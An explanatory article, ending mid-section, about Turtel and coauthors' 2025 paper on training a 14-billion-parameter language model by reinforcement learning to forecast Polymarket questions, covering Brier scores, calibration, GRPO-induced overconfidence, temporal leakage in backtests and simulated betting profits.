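# Turtel and coauthors' 2025 paper on training a language model to forecast by reinforcement learning

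## The paper, its authors and how forecasts are scored

Judgmental forecasting means assigning a probability to a future event, such as an election result or the date of a stock-market listing, when no ready statistical model supplies the answer. Large language models can attempt it too. Given a question and some recent news, a model writes out its reasoning and ends with a number between 0 and 1. Researchers had built several such systems by mid-2025. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) observed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the best of them mostly relied on existing models, without training them specifically to forecast.

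Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a language model to forecast yes-or-no questions with known answers, rewarding it according to how close each probability came to the outcome. The model had 14 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of the leading laboratories. On later questions from the prediction market Polymarket, it matched or beat the accuracy of OpenAI's o1, a leading model of late 2024, since superseded, that works through a long chain of reasoning before answering. The trained model's probabilities also agreed much better with how often events occurred, and simulated bets using its forecasts at past market prices made a profit. Polymarket's own prices, however, were more accurate than every model in the comparison.

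### Authors, versions and a predecessor

Ben Turtel, Danny Franklin and Kris Skotheim wrote the paper at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that sells forecasting models, with Luke Hewitt of Stanford University and Philipp Schoenegger of the London School of Economics. Turtel, who previously spent more than six years as a software engineer at Google, founded and runs the company. According to *The Future is the Label*, a page of company news, Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, two philanthropic funders, awarded Lightning Rod Labs grants of $1.6 million in September 2026, partly to scale up its forecasters. Three of the five authors therefore had a commercial interest in the method working. The company's proprietary software produced 100,000 of the training questions, so outsiders cannot fully inspect how those questions were made. Both facts are reasons to want independent tests, though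 neither is evidence against the reported results.

Turtel and coauthors posted the first version on the preprint server arXiv on 23 May 2025 and a revision on 30 July. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper in November 2025. The first and published versions use different test sets and report different results, so their numbers are not interchangeable.

Three of the authors, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger, had already tried a simpler way of learning from outcomes in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (February 2025). They used two 14-billion-parameter models, Phi-4 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered a Polymarket question, then answered it again, up to four more times, until it gave a different probability. The authors ranked the two answers by how close their probabilities were to the outcome. If the event did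 not happen, an answer that gave 4% ranked above one that gave 8%. They then trained the models on about 9,400 such pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other.

Training reduced the average squared error of the forecasts on 2,300 later questions by 7–10%, from 0.221 to 0.200 for Phi-4 and from 0.212 to 0.197 for DeepSeek-R1. This put both level with OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, at 0.196. As a control, Turtel and colleagues repeated the training with the rankings shuffled at random. DeepSeek-R1 did not improve, but Phi-4 still improved to 0.214, so perhaps a third of its original gain did not come from learning which forecast was better. The researchers suspected that Phi-4, whose knowledge stopped earlier than DeepSeek-R1's, had picked up facts from the news articles in the training text.

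### Why forecasting is hard to reward

The later paper replaced DPO with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced by *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models. In RLVR, the model samples answers to a question, and each answer, together with its reasoning, is called a rollout. An objective check scores every rollout, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers had commonly scored answers with a reward model, a second network that learns to imitate human preferences. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verification function. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, explains that the method suits mathematics and coding best because a program can often check whether an answer in those fields is correct and score it 1 or 0.

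A forecast can also be checked objectively, because the event eventually happens or doesn't. But the result may come months later, and it is a single yes or no, while the model has to learn a probability. The result also depends on chance. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and the model gives it 0.9. One time in ten the event does not occur, and training then penalises a forecast that nobody with the same information could have improved. A careless forecast of 0.1 would have scored much better. Chance doesn't affect the check on a correct proof or a working program in this way. Luck averages out only over many questions, which is a good reason to train on tens of thousands of them.

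To avoid waiting for outcomes, Turtel and colleagues trained the model on questions that had already resolved and showed it only headlines from before each forecast date. Much of their work on the training algorithm went into keeping the model stable despite the noise, which they could not avoid.

### How a market price becomes a probability

Polymarket, where people trade on the outcomes of real events, supplied 10,000 of the training questions, all of the test questions and the toughest benchmark. According to its documentation, one dollar of collateral creates one Yes share and one No share. When the question resolves, the winning share pays $1 and the losing share pays nothing.

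If a Yes share that pays $1 when the event happens trades at $0.65, a trader who puts the chance at 80% expects it to pay 80 cents on average, and so expects to gain 15 cents by buying. Someone who puts the chance at 50% would rather sell. Their orders move the price until buyers and sellers balance, so a price of $0.65 can serve as an estimate of 65%.

A prediction market's price is a rough estimate of an event's probability. The displayed price is normally the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. In an example from Polymarket, offers at $0.34 and $0.40 produce a displayed price of 37%, although anyone buying at that moment pays $0.40. Fees can also distort prices. In *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, Whelan starts with a model in which the price equals the true probability and finds that fees on winnings make the two differ. Even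 so, the price pools the judgement of many people with money at stake, and a model that reads the news has no obvious advantage over them.

### The Brier score

To compare a model with a market, or one model with another, the authors needed a measure of accuracy for probabilities. They used the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared difference between forecast and outcome:

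(p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens, because (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way, so a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 overall.

The score has a property that matters a great deal for training: on average, a forecaster does best by reporting the true probability. Call that probability q. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)²; with probability 1 − q it does not, and the score is p². The expected score is therefore

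q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the forecast. The term before it is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so p = q gives the lowest expected score. With q = 0.8, the honest forecast of 0.8 averages 0.16, a forecast of 1 averages 0.20 and a forecast of 0.5 averages 0.25. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper when only the honest forecast gets the best expected score.

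Many reasonable-looking measures fail this test. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, points out that the plain distance between forecast and outcome does, because a forecaster minimises it by reporting 1 whenever the chance is above one half and 0 whenever it is below. The February ranking had a similar flaw. Suppose an event has a 30% chance and two forecasts of it are 0.3 and 0.1. The event does not happen seven times out of ten, and each time 0.1 ranks higher, so the training pairs mostly favour the wrong forecast. Ranking the pairs by Brier score would give the same order. Keeping the size of each error helps. The average Brier score is 0.21 for the forecast of 0.3 and 0.25 for the forecast of 0.1, because the forecast of 0.1 is penalised heavily the three times out of ten that the event occurs.

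The February results fit this account but do not prove it. After training, the share of DeepSeek-R1's forecasts that were confident and right (a score below 0.05) rose from 23% to 33%, and the share that were confident and wrong (a score above 0.5) rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. In the later paper, Turtel and colleagues used the negative Brier score as the reward.

The leftover term q(1 − q) is large for events near 50% and tiny for rare ones, so an average Brier score depends on the questions as well as the forecaster. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips scores about 0.125. One who knows only that the rare events have a 5% chance but improves on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.10, and looks clearly better. Scores are directly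 comparable only on the same set of questions, which rules out directly comparing numbers from the two versions of the paper.

### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) used as its main measure. To compute it, one sorts the forecasts into bins by their stated probability and finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the observed frequency. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

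Suppose a model makes 100 forecasts, giving 60 events a probability of 0.2 and the other 40 a probability of 0.7. If 15 of the 60 events happen, their frequency is 0.25, which differs from the forecast by 0.05. If 24 of the 40 happen, their frequency is 0.60, which differs from the forecast by 0.10. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the forecasts, so it is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

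For the published version, Turtel and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of forecasts, about 126 in each. If a forecaster correctly gives 126 independent events a 50% chance, the observed frequency will typically differ from 50% by about four percentage points by chance alone. So even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would not get an ECE of zero, and small differences in ECE between models deserve little weight.

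Good calibration can also be nearly useless. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a papal conclave with 100 cardinals and a question on whether each will become pope. A forecaster who answers 1% every time is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one in a hundred succeeds, but gives no information about which cardinal is more likely to win. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster is less well calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.01 rather than zero, because one in five front-runners (20%) wins and none of the others do. However, the informed forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099. The first forecaster's answers lack sharpness, the statistical term for how far forecasts move away from the average.

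Among trained models too, the one with the best Brier score may not have the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same starting model with five different strictly proper scores as rewards. Training on the Brier score gave the lowest Brier score, 0.1648, but training on a logarithmic score gave the lowest ECE, 0.043 against 0.057, with a Brier score almost as good. They ran the training only once per reward, so the exact ordering may not be robust. Still, a claim that one model is "better calibrated" than another should include a measure of accuracy.

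### Backtests and temporal leakage

The most trustworthy way to test a forecaster is to record its forecasts on open questions, wait for the answers, then score them. This live test can take months or years, so researchers usually run a backtest instead. They ask about events whose outcomes they already know and restrict the model to information from before a chosen forecast date.

The danger is temporal leakage, in which information from after that date still reaches the model. A wrongly dated web page can cause it. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to pages dated between January and September 2024. The search engine returned a page dated 14 January that highlighted the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. A model with that page in its prompt would need no forecasting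 skill to name the winner.

The results in both 2025 papers, including the betting profits, come from backtests. The authors placed hypothetical bets at old prices on questions that had already resolved, although Lightning Rod Labs describes the profits on its news page as coming from "live trading simulations".

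## How the model was trained, and which changes helped

Turtel and colleagues collected 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket and used them for training much as a backtest would. They gave each question a forecast date, drawn at random between the day the market opened and the day it was due to close. They then used Exa.ai, a search service that programs can query, to find news headlines from before that date, and put the question and headlines in the prompt.

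Turtel and coauthors gave these prompts to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Its developers had made it by further training an open model, Qwen 2.5-14B, on about 800,000 worked answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. As a result, it already wrote out long chains of reasoning before it was trained to forecast. For each prompt it produced several rollouts (four under GRPO), each meant to end in a probability.

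A program searched each rollout for that probability and computed the reward, which was the negative of the Brier score and did not depend on the quality of the reasoning. A rollout with no readable probability received −1, the same as complete confidence in the wrong outcome, so giving a number was never worse than giving none. (In tests, the authors instead scored a missing forecast as if it were 0.5.) The training algorithm then updated the model in favour of rollouts with higher rewards.

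The model saw each question only once, in date order. Turtel and colleagues avoided repeats because, they write, returning to past questions after the outcomes are known leads to severe overfitting. The model can then learn the answers instead of learning to forecast. Headlines attached to a question from June may also reveal the answer to a question from May, so date order ensures that the model has finished with the May question before it sees them.

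Because the model sees each question only once, more training requires more questions. For a second set of experiments, the authors added 100,000 questions that a language model had written, along with their answers, from dated text such as news. They merged these with the original 10,000 in date order. Training ran on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors.

### Three ways to compute the advantage

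A raw reward says little about how good a rollout was, because Brier scores depend so much on the question. Algorithms of this kind therefore subtract a baseline from the reward. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training reinforces the rollout, and a negative advantage makes the rollout less likely. The authors compared three versions:

GRPO: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Modified GRPO: Aᵢ = rᵢ − μ

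ReMax: Aᵢ = rᵢ − bᵢ

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards of all the rollouts on the same question. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) subtracts μ from rᵢ to compare each rollout with the others on the same question. It then divides by σ to put every question on a common scale, which keeps the updates a steady size. Modified GRPO leaves out the division by σ and is otherwise identical.

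In ReMax, b is a baseline that comes from outside the group, and there are two conflicting accounts of it. Turtel and colleagues describe a learned baseline, a separate predictor of the reward, and give the learning rate and squared-error loss they used to train it. Li, Xu and colleagues, who introduced the method in *ReMax* (2023), instead have the model answer the same prompt once more, always choosing the most likely next word, and use that answer's reward as the baseline. They did this to avoid training a second network, which cut memory use by about half. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives the same account of the baseline as *ReMax*.

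So either the forecasting experiments used a variant of ReMax, or the description is wrong, and anyone who wants to reproduce the best-scoring model needs to know which. The difference matters less in theory. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting their baseline leaves the average update unchanged, because the baseline does not depend on the rollout being evaluated, and they note that any constant would do the same. A baseline learned from the prompt alone also leaves the average update unchanged, but dividing by the standard deviation changes it.

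### Why the division causes overconfidence

Suppose an event has a true chance of 10% and the model forecasts 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 in four rollouts. The Brier score is strictly proper, so training should favour 0.10. The table shows each forecast's reward under both outcomes and its expected advantage, with the outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

| Forecast | Reward if it does not happen | Reward if it happens | Expected advantage, no division | Expected advantage, with division |
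|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.0025 | −0.9025 | +0.001 | +0.89 |
| 0.10 | −0.0100 | −0.8100 | +0.004 | +0.51 |
| 0.15 | −0.0225 | −0.7225 | +0.001 | −0.19 |
| 0.20 | −0.0400 | −0.6400 | −0.006 | −1.22 |

Without the division, 0.10 comes out ahead. With it, the overconfident 0.05 does.

The forecast of 0.05 shows why. Its reward is 0.016 above the group's mean when the event does not happen, and 0.134 below the mean when it does. The loss is about eight times the gain, which should deter the model from forecasting too low. But the standard deviation of the four rewards is also much larger when the event happens, at 0.098 compared with 0.014. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the gain into 1.14 and the loss into 1.37. The loss is then only 1.2 times the gain and occurs a ninth as often, so it does little to deter forecasts that are too low.

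Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, a paper on training forecasting agents, derive what the model is aiming at instead. For a yes-or-no question with true probability q, and many rollouts per question, their result is that the division replaces q by

q′ = (q/σ₁) / (q/σ₁ + (1 − q)/σ₀)

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the rewards when the event does and does not happen. The two probabilities agree only if σ₁ and σ₀ are equal (or if q is 0 or 1). For a model that gives the four forecasts above equally often, q′ is about 0.016. Training pushes it as if a 10% event had a chance of 1.6%.

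The distortion also reinforces itself. If the rollouts cluster tightly around some forecast p, then σ₀/σ₁ is approximately p/(1 − p), so the target odds are approximately the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current forecast. Suppose an event's true probability is 10%. When the model forecasts 0.5, where the odds are 1, the target is correct. By the time its forecasts reach 0.10, the target has moved to odds of 1 to 81, or about 1.2%, and it keeps falling as the forecasts fall. For events more likely than not, the same rule drives forecasts towards 1. The logarithmic score gives the same ratio, so switching to that reward would not help.

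### Experiments that isolate the division

Turtel and colleagues had given the intuition behind this argument but not a proof. In August 2025, Bereket and Leskovec supplied most of a proof in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, along with two experiments outside forecasting. They rewarded the model with the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual outcome.

Their first experiment used 10,000 made-up questions in 20 categories. They gave each category a hidden probability and used it to draw yes-or-no answers at random. In place of a language model, they trained a table that learned which of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, to assign to each category. Under GRPO, the table learned to assign 0.01 to every category with a hidden probability below one half and 0.99 to every category above it. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when GRPO's division by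 the standard deviation of the rewards was removed.

In the second experiment, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in human cells. On genes left out of training, the ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy, counting a forecast above 50% as a yes, was 67% with the division and 68% without it, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the worse calibration.

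The figure of 0.292 is close to a worst case for GRPO. Training ran for 16 passes through the data, and Bereket and Leskovec evaluated GRPO at the point where the other methods did best, because they wanted to see how it would eventually perform. Its score on validation data had begun to fall much earlier, and stopping then would have produced a better model.

Their proof shows that, without the division, the expected advantage of any forecast is exactly (G − 1)/G times its true advantage, where G is the number of rollouts, because each rollout makes up 1/G of the mean it is compared with. With four rollouts, every advantage shrinks to three quarters of its true size, so their order stays the same. The division multiplies the contributions from the two outcomes by different factors, approximately 1/σ₁ and 1/σ₀, and so can change the order. This second result is an approximation that assumes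 a large group. Four rollouts is not a large group, but the worked example shows that the effect can be strong even at that size.

Bereket and Leskovec also tested Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that subtracts a learned baseline and does not rescale. Its ECE on the gene task was 0.038. This is reassuring about the forecasting model because Turtel and colleagues say they also used a learned baseline, under the name ReMax.

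Bereket and Leskovec found the same bias with the Brier reward, but they only computed the advantages and did not train a model with it. In October 2026, Ye and colleagues used the Brier reward to train GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, on Polymarket questions, some with more than two possible outcomes. They trained it with and without the division, changing nothing else. The division made the Brier score steadily worse during training and left the share of correct top choices about the same. Most of the damage was to calibration, because the forecasts were too extreme. They found the same pattern when they trained with the logarithmic score.

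A short run of ordinary GRPO does not necessarily ruin a forecaster. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) report that one pass of GRPO with a Brier reward, over about 2,100 questions, reduced ECE from 0.185 to 0.128, though they do not say whether they kept the division. The bias grows with training, and a model that starts badly calibrated may improve for a while before it overshoots.

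### Broken output and the guards against it

The forecasting model trained with plain GRPO behaved much as the theory predicts. It gave probabilities below 10% or above 90% in 39.3% of its forecasts, and many of these were exactly 0 or 1. One question was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference with Emmanuel Macron. The model's reasoning described this as very unlikely, and its forecast was 0.000. In another case, its output gave the probability as 1 "unless I'm missing something".

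Under Modified GRPO the share fell to 7.9%. The two runs differed only in the division, so this is good evidence that the division caused most of the extreme forecasts. But the share alone does not measure error, because some events do have a 3% chance, and a model that never forecasts such low probabilities lacks sharpness. The Brier score also gives little reason to avoid a forecast of exactly zero. For an event with a 2% chance, a forecast of 0 scores on average only 0.0004 worse than a forecast of 2%.

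Modified GRPO instead produced some answers that switched between Chinese and English mid-sentence, and others that broke off into fragments and gibberish. The reward didn't discourage this, because a garbled rollout that ended in a good forecast scored as well as a clear one. Turtel and colleagues warn that updates without the division are more sensitive to outliers. Another cause may be the other terms in the training objective, including a small bonus for varied word choice. In the worked example, the division raises typical advantages from less than 0.01 to about 1, so without it these terms weigh more by comparison. Turtel and colleagues kept the bonus the same in every run and did not test whether it contributed.

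To fix this, Turtel and coauthors added a scorer that read each answer and reduced its reward in proportion to how much out-of-place foreign text and gibberish it contained. The scorer also deducted a fixed penalty if the reasoning did not explain the final answer, could give a bonus for a good explanation, and cut off any text beyond 16,000 characters. These adjustments depend on the writing rather than the probability, so in principle the model still does best by forecasting honestly. Ye and colleagues prove this for their own format penalties, as long as the model can satisfy every check without making its forecasts worse.

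The published description is not enough to rebuild the guards. It omits the sizes of the penalties, and its rule for formatting errors is unclear. According to the description, a formatting error sets the reward to zero. But the reward is minus the Brier score, so a perfect forecast also earns zero, and the rule taken literally would reward a malformed answer just as highly. Presumably the code used a shifted scale, or the zero applied only to the scorer's part of the reward.

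With the guards on and the generated questions added, 13.1% of forecasts fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability range, and gibberish became rarer but did not disappear. The authors do not say which algorithm this run used. The guards and extra data together cut the share of extreme forecasts by two thirds if it was plain GRPO, but raised it if it was Modified GRPO.

### What each change contributed

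The first version of the paper gives Brier scores for all the methods on one set of test questions:

| Method | Training questions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | none | 0.214 |
| GRPO | 10,000 | 0.210 |
| Modified GRPO | 10,000 | 0.206 |
| DPO | 10,000 | 0.205 |
| ReMax | 10,000 | 0.197 |
| ReMax | 110,000 | 0.195 |
| ReMax, seven-run ensemble | 110,000 | 0.193 |

In the table's cleanest comparison, removing the division improved the score by 0.004. The forecasts themselves changed strikingly, but the gain was small and only brought the method level with DPO, the simpler technique from the February paper.

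ReMax improved on Modified GRPO by a further 0.009, but the baseline was not the only difference between them. Turtel and colleagues set the learning rate for ReMax twice as high. Their GRPO formula also caps how far one update can change the probability of a word and averages over the length of each answer, while their ReMax formula does neither. A model that takes larger steps may learn more in a single pass. The result is a good reason to use their ReMax recipe, but it does not show that the baseline caused the improvement. The reported confidence intervals do not resolve this, because they reflect the choice of test questions and not the variation between training runs.

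The generated questions helped ReMax surprisingly little. Training on eleven times as many questions lowered the score from 0.197 to 0.195, and a difference at least that large would occur about 28% of the time if the extra data had no effect (p = 0.28). The first 10,000 questions had improved the score by 0.017. The model may have already learned most of what it could from headlines, or the generated questions may have been too unlike Polymarket's.

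The seven-run ensemble beat the 10,000-question model by a significant margin, but this is weak evidence about the effect of the data. The ensemble needs only one trained model, which answers the same question seven times; the abstract of the published version suggests that the authors took the median. Combining answers helps almost any forecaster whose answers to the same question vary. The Brier score of an average forecast equals the average of the individual Brier scores minus the variance of the forecasts. For a gain of 0.002, the answers would typically need to differ from their average by only four or five percentage points. A fair comparison would use an ensemble of each model, since the 10,000-question model could have had the same benefit without extra training.

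In the published version, which used different test questions, ReMax scored 0.199 after 10,000 questions and the ensemble 0.190 after 110,000. The improvement looks larger, but it again combines the effects of the generated data and the ensembling. Modified GRPO provides better evidence for the generated questions. It scored 0.192 after training on the larger set, an improvement of 0.023 on the untrained model, compared with only 0.008 after 10,000 questions in the first version. Because the test sets differ, this is only weak evidence that extra data helped the weaker algorithm catch up. The guards, added to keep training stable on the larger set, may also have helped. Training Modified GRPO with the guards on the original 10,000 questions would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report such a run.

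## The test on past Polymarket questions

For the published version, Turtel and colleagues tested their models on 1,265 resolved Polymarket questions. As in training, they gave each question a random forecast date and news headlines from before that date. They recorded the market's price at that moment as the benchmark and left out questions that nobody had traded on. They also set three rules to keep later information out of the test.

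### Safeguards against leaked answers

Every test forecast has a date after the last training question resolved, so the model cannot carry later outcomes from training into the test.

Turtel and coauthors also kept only questions that were originally scheduled to close by the time they built the dataset. This guards against what Paleka and colleagues call logical leakage. Suppose someone assembles a test in March from resolved questions, and one asks whether a minister will resign before December. That question can't resolve to no until December, so its presence in the test reveals that the minister resigned. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier benchmark had resolved early and needed no forecasting.

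The remaining rule deals with wrongly dated news. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 checked the headlines for each question and flagged any that contained relevant facts nobody should have known on the forecast date. Turtel and coauthors dropped the whole question if o3 flagged any of its headlines.

In the first version of the paper, from May 2025, Turtel and coauthors claimed to fully remove look-ahead bias (another name for temporal leakage). Paleka and colleagues published their warnings about backtests in general days later. Turtel and coauthors cited these warnings and added safeguards in the July revision, and in the published version they claim only to minimise the possibility of leakage.

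### What could still leak

The more modest wording is right, because some leaks are hard to filter out. A search engine restricted to old pages still ranks them with present-day software, which reflects what later became important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only with the pandemic. The high ranking of such a page is a hint about the future, but the page itself is old and contains no later fact for o3 to flag.

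Filters also miss some obvious leaks. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For each of 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, they retrieved about 100 pages using Google's filter for pages from before the question opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one page revealed the answer. They then had a language model forecast 93 of these questions. Its Brier score was 0.242 when it saw only clean pages and 0.108 when it saw only pages with strong or complete leaks.

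These rates probably overstate the problem for the Polymarket test. Turtel and colleagues used a different search service, Exa.ai, and showed the model only headlines, so it could not see text added later to an old page or links to newer stories beside an old article. Those are two of the routes for leaks that El Lahib and colleagues describe. But the language model El Lahib and colleagues used to grade leaks agreed exactly with human graders on only 76% of documents. The o3 filter will make mistakes too, and Turtel and colleagues do not report how accurate it was or how many questions it removed.

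Even weak leaks matter more than one might expect. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as something that moves a forecast part of the way from its honest value to the true outcome. If it moves the forecast by a fraction w of that distance, the remaining error is 1 − w times as large. The Brier score squares the error, so the leak removes this share of the honest score:

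1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

Suppose an honest forecaster gives a probability of 0.3 to an event that then happens, for a Brier score of 0.49. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 0.65, cuts the score to about 0.12. This reduction is three quarters of what knowing the answer would bring, and moving 30% of the way (w = 0.3) would bring 51%. Leaks improve the score most on surprising results, where the honest forecast was furthest from the outcome.

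Zhang and Stadie checked this by deliberately leaking answers. They trained two copies of one language model on the same extra text, except that one copy's text stated the outcomes of certain forecasting questions. One such document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. The formula predicted the pattern fairly well but overestimated the gain on the hardest questions. The experiment covers one model, and the answers leaked through training rather than through headlines in a prompt. But the gain from one document is about as large as the trained forecaster's published lead over o1.

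### Accuracy and calibration against o1 and the market

The first and published versions tell somewhat different stories about the seven-run ensemble, the authors' best forecaster.

| | First version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 3,300 | 1,265 |
| Brier score: ensemble | 0.193 | 0.190 |
| Brier score: o1 | 0.197 | 0.202 |
| Ensemble against o1 | p = 0.23 | p < 0.05 |
| Brier score: Polymarket | 0.162 | 0.151 |
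| ECE: ensemble | 0.042 | 0.062 |
| ECE: o1 | 0.090 | 0.093 |
| ECE: Polymarket | 0.043 | 0.043 |

In both versions of the paper, training and ensembling together closed about 40% of the gap in Brier score between the untrained model and the market. In the published version, the market's score was still better by 0.039, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

Turtel and coauthors claimed a tie with o1 on accuracy in the first version of the paper and a lead in the published one. The published version is inconsistent, though, because they write in the introduction that the ensemble achieves the same accuracy as o1 and in the results section that it is significantly more accurate. Judging by the p-values, the lead has a standard error of roughly 0.003 in the first version and 0.005 in the published one, so a true lead of about 0.006 would fit both measurements.

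Whether the comparison was fair depends on whether o1 saw the headlines, and it very probably did. Turtel and colleagues say only that they gave it "the same question text", but an August 2025 post by Lightning Rod Labs, *Foresight-32B Beats Frontier LLMs on Live Polymarket Predictions*, says that every model in the company's backtests got the same prompt, news and context.

The ensemble combined seven answers, which improved the trained model's score by 0.002 in the paper's first version. o1 probably did not get seven attempts, since the paper mentions no repeated sampling for it. A fairer comparison is between o1 and the model trained with Modified GRPO, which the paper reports without ensembling. That model scored 0.192 in the published version, 0.010 better than o1, but the difference is not statistically significant. The evidence that the small model beats o1 is therefore weak, though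 roughly equaling o1 is still a notable result.

Some of the improvement may come from fresher information instead of better judgement. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model trained on events in date order absorbs facts about those events. By the time of the test, the forecaster had been trained on up to 110,000 recent questions with known answers, while o1 had only its older training and the headlines in the prompt. Using such knowledge is legitimate, because all of it predates the test forecasts, but any improvement that came from it would fade as the model aged. The February paper's control with shuffled rankings helped to separate these two sources of improvement. Turtel and colleagues report no similar control for the later paper.

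Calibration, by contrast, got worse between versions. The ensemble's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.042 in the first version, about the same as the market's 0.043, but 0.062 in the published version, where the market's was again 0.043. Part of the rise may come from the smaller test, since chance alone would typically give a perfectly calibrated forecaster an ECE of about 0.03 on the published version's 1,265 questions and 0.02 on the first version's 3,300. The 95% confidence interval for the ensemble's published ECE runs from 0.041 to 0.082, which just includes the market's figure. The published data therefore no longer support a claim of market-level calibration, though they do not rule it out. The ensemble's calibration advantage over o1 looks more solid, since it is large in both versions and the ensemble is also more accurate.

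### The simulated bets

A model that is less accurate than the market overall may still have information that the market price doesn't reflect. To look for such information, Turtel and colleagues had each model bet on every test question. The model bought one Yes share if its probability was above the market price and one No share if it was below. They added one cent to the price of each share for fees and slippage (the difference between the quoted price and the price a trader gets).

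If the market price implies a 60% chance, a model that predicts 70% buys Yes for $0.61. It gains $0.39 if the event happens and loses $0.61 if it doesn't. A model that predicts 50% buys No for $0.41. In either case, the bet is the same however far the model's prediction is from the market's.

In the published version, the ensemble made $52 on bets costing $433, a return of 12%. Each winning share pays $1, so the cost and profit imply that about 485 of the 1,265 bets won. The average bet cost 34 cents. The ensemble therefore mostly bought the side with the lower market probability, as one would expect of a forecaster whose probabilities are less extreme than the market's. For example, if the market's probability is 90% and the model's is 80%, the rule buys No for 11 cents.

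Without the added cents, the prices paid implied about 420 wins, 65 fewer than the ensemble got. If the market prices were right and the bets were independent, the number of wins would typically vary by about 14, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

Nearly all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. On those questions, the ensemble's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the price implied and returned about 20%. When the market price was close to 0% or 100%, the ensemble's bets against the market did no better than chance.

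This pattern explains how a less accurate forecaster can make money. The Brier score depends on how far a forecast is from the truth, but the forecast affects profit only by determining which side to bet on. If the market correctly gives an event a 95% chance and the model gives it 75%, the model's Brier score is worse by 0.04 on average, but its bet, a No share worth 5 cents bought for 6, loses only a cent. If another event has a true chance of 60%, and the market prices it at 50% while the model gives it 70%, both are off by ten points and have the same expected Brier score, but the model buys a share worth 60 cents for 51. Over the two bets, the model earns an average of 4 cents each despite a worse average Brier score than the market's. The ensemble's actual profit was also about 4 cents a bet.

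The profits are weaker evidence of which model is better. o1 made $39, $13 less than the ensemble, but Turtel and colleagues report no significance test for that gap. If the two models took opposite sides on just one question in ten, chance would typically produce a gap of about $9. Modified GRPO made $54, slightly more than the ensemble, despite having a slightly worse Brier score.

The first version reported profits of $127 for the ensemble and $92 for o1 (p = 0.037). Its totals are not comparable with the later ones because it used a larger test set and a more selective betting rule, which skipped some questions. The published version also includes a test of a selective rule, which bets only when the expected gain is at least the model's ECE. This kept almost all the profit. But if the threshold is the ECE measured on these same test questions, a real trader could not have known it in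 advance.

### How far to trust the profit

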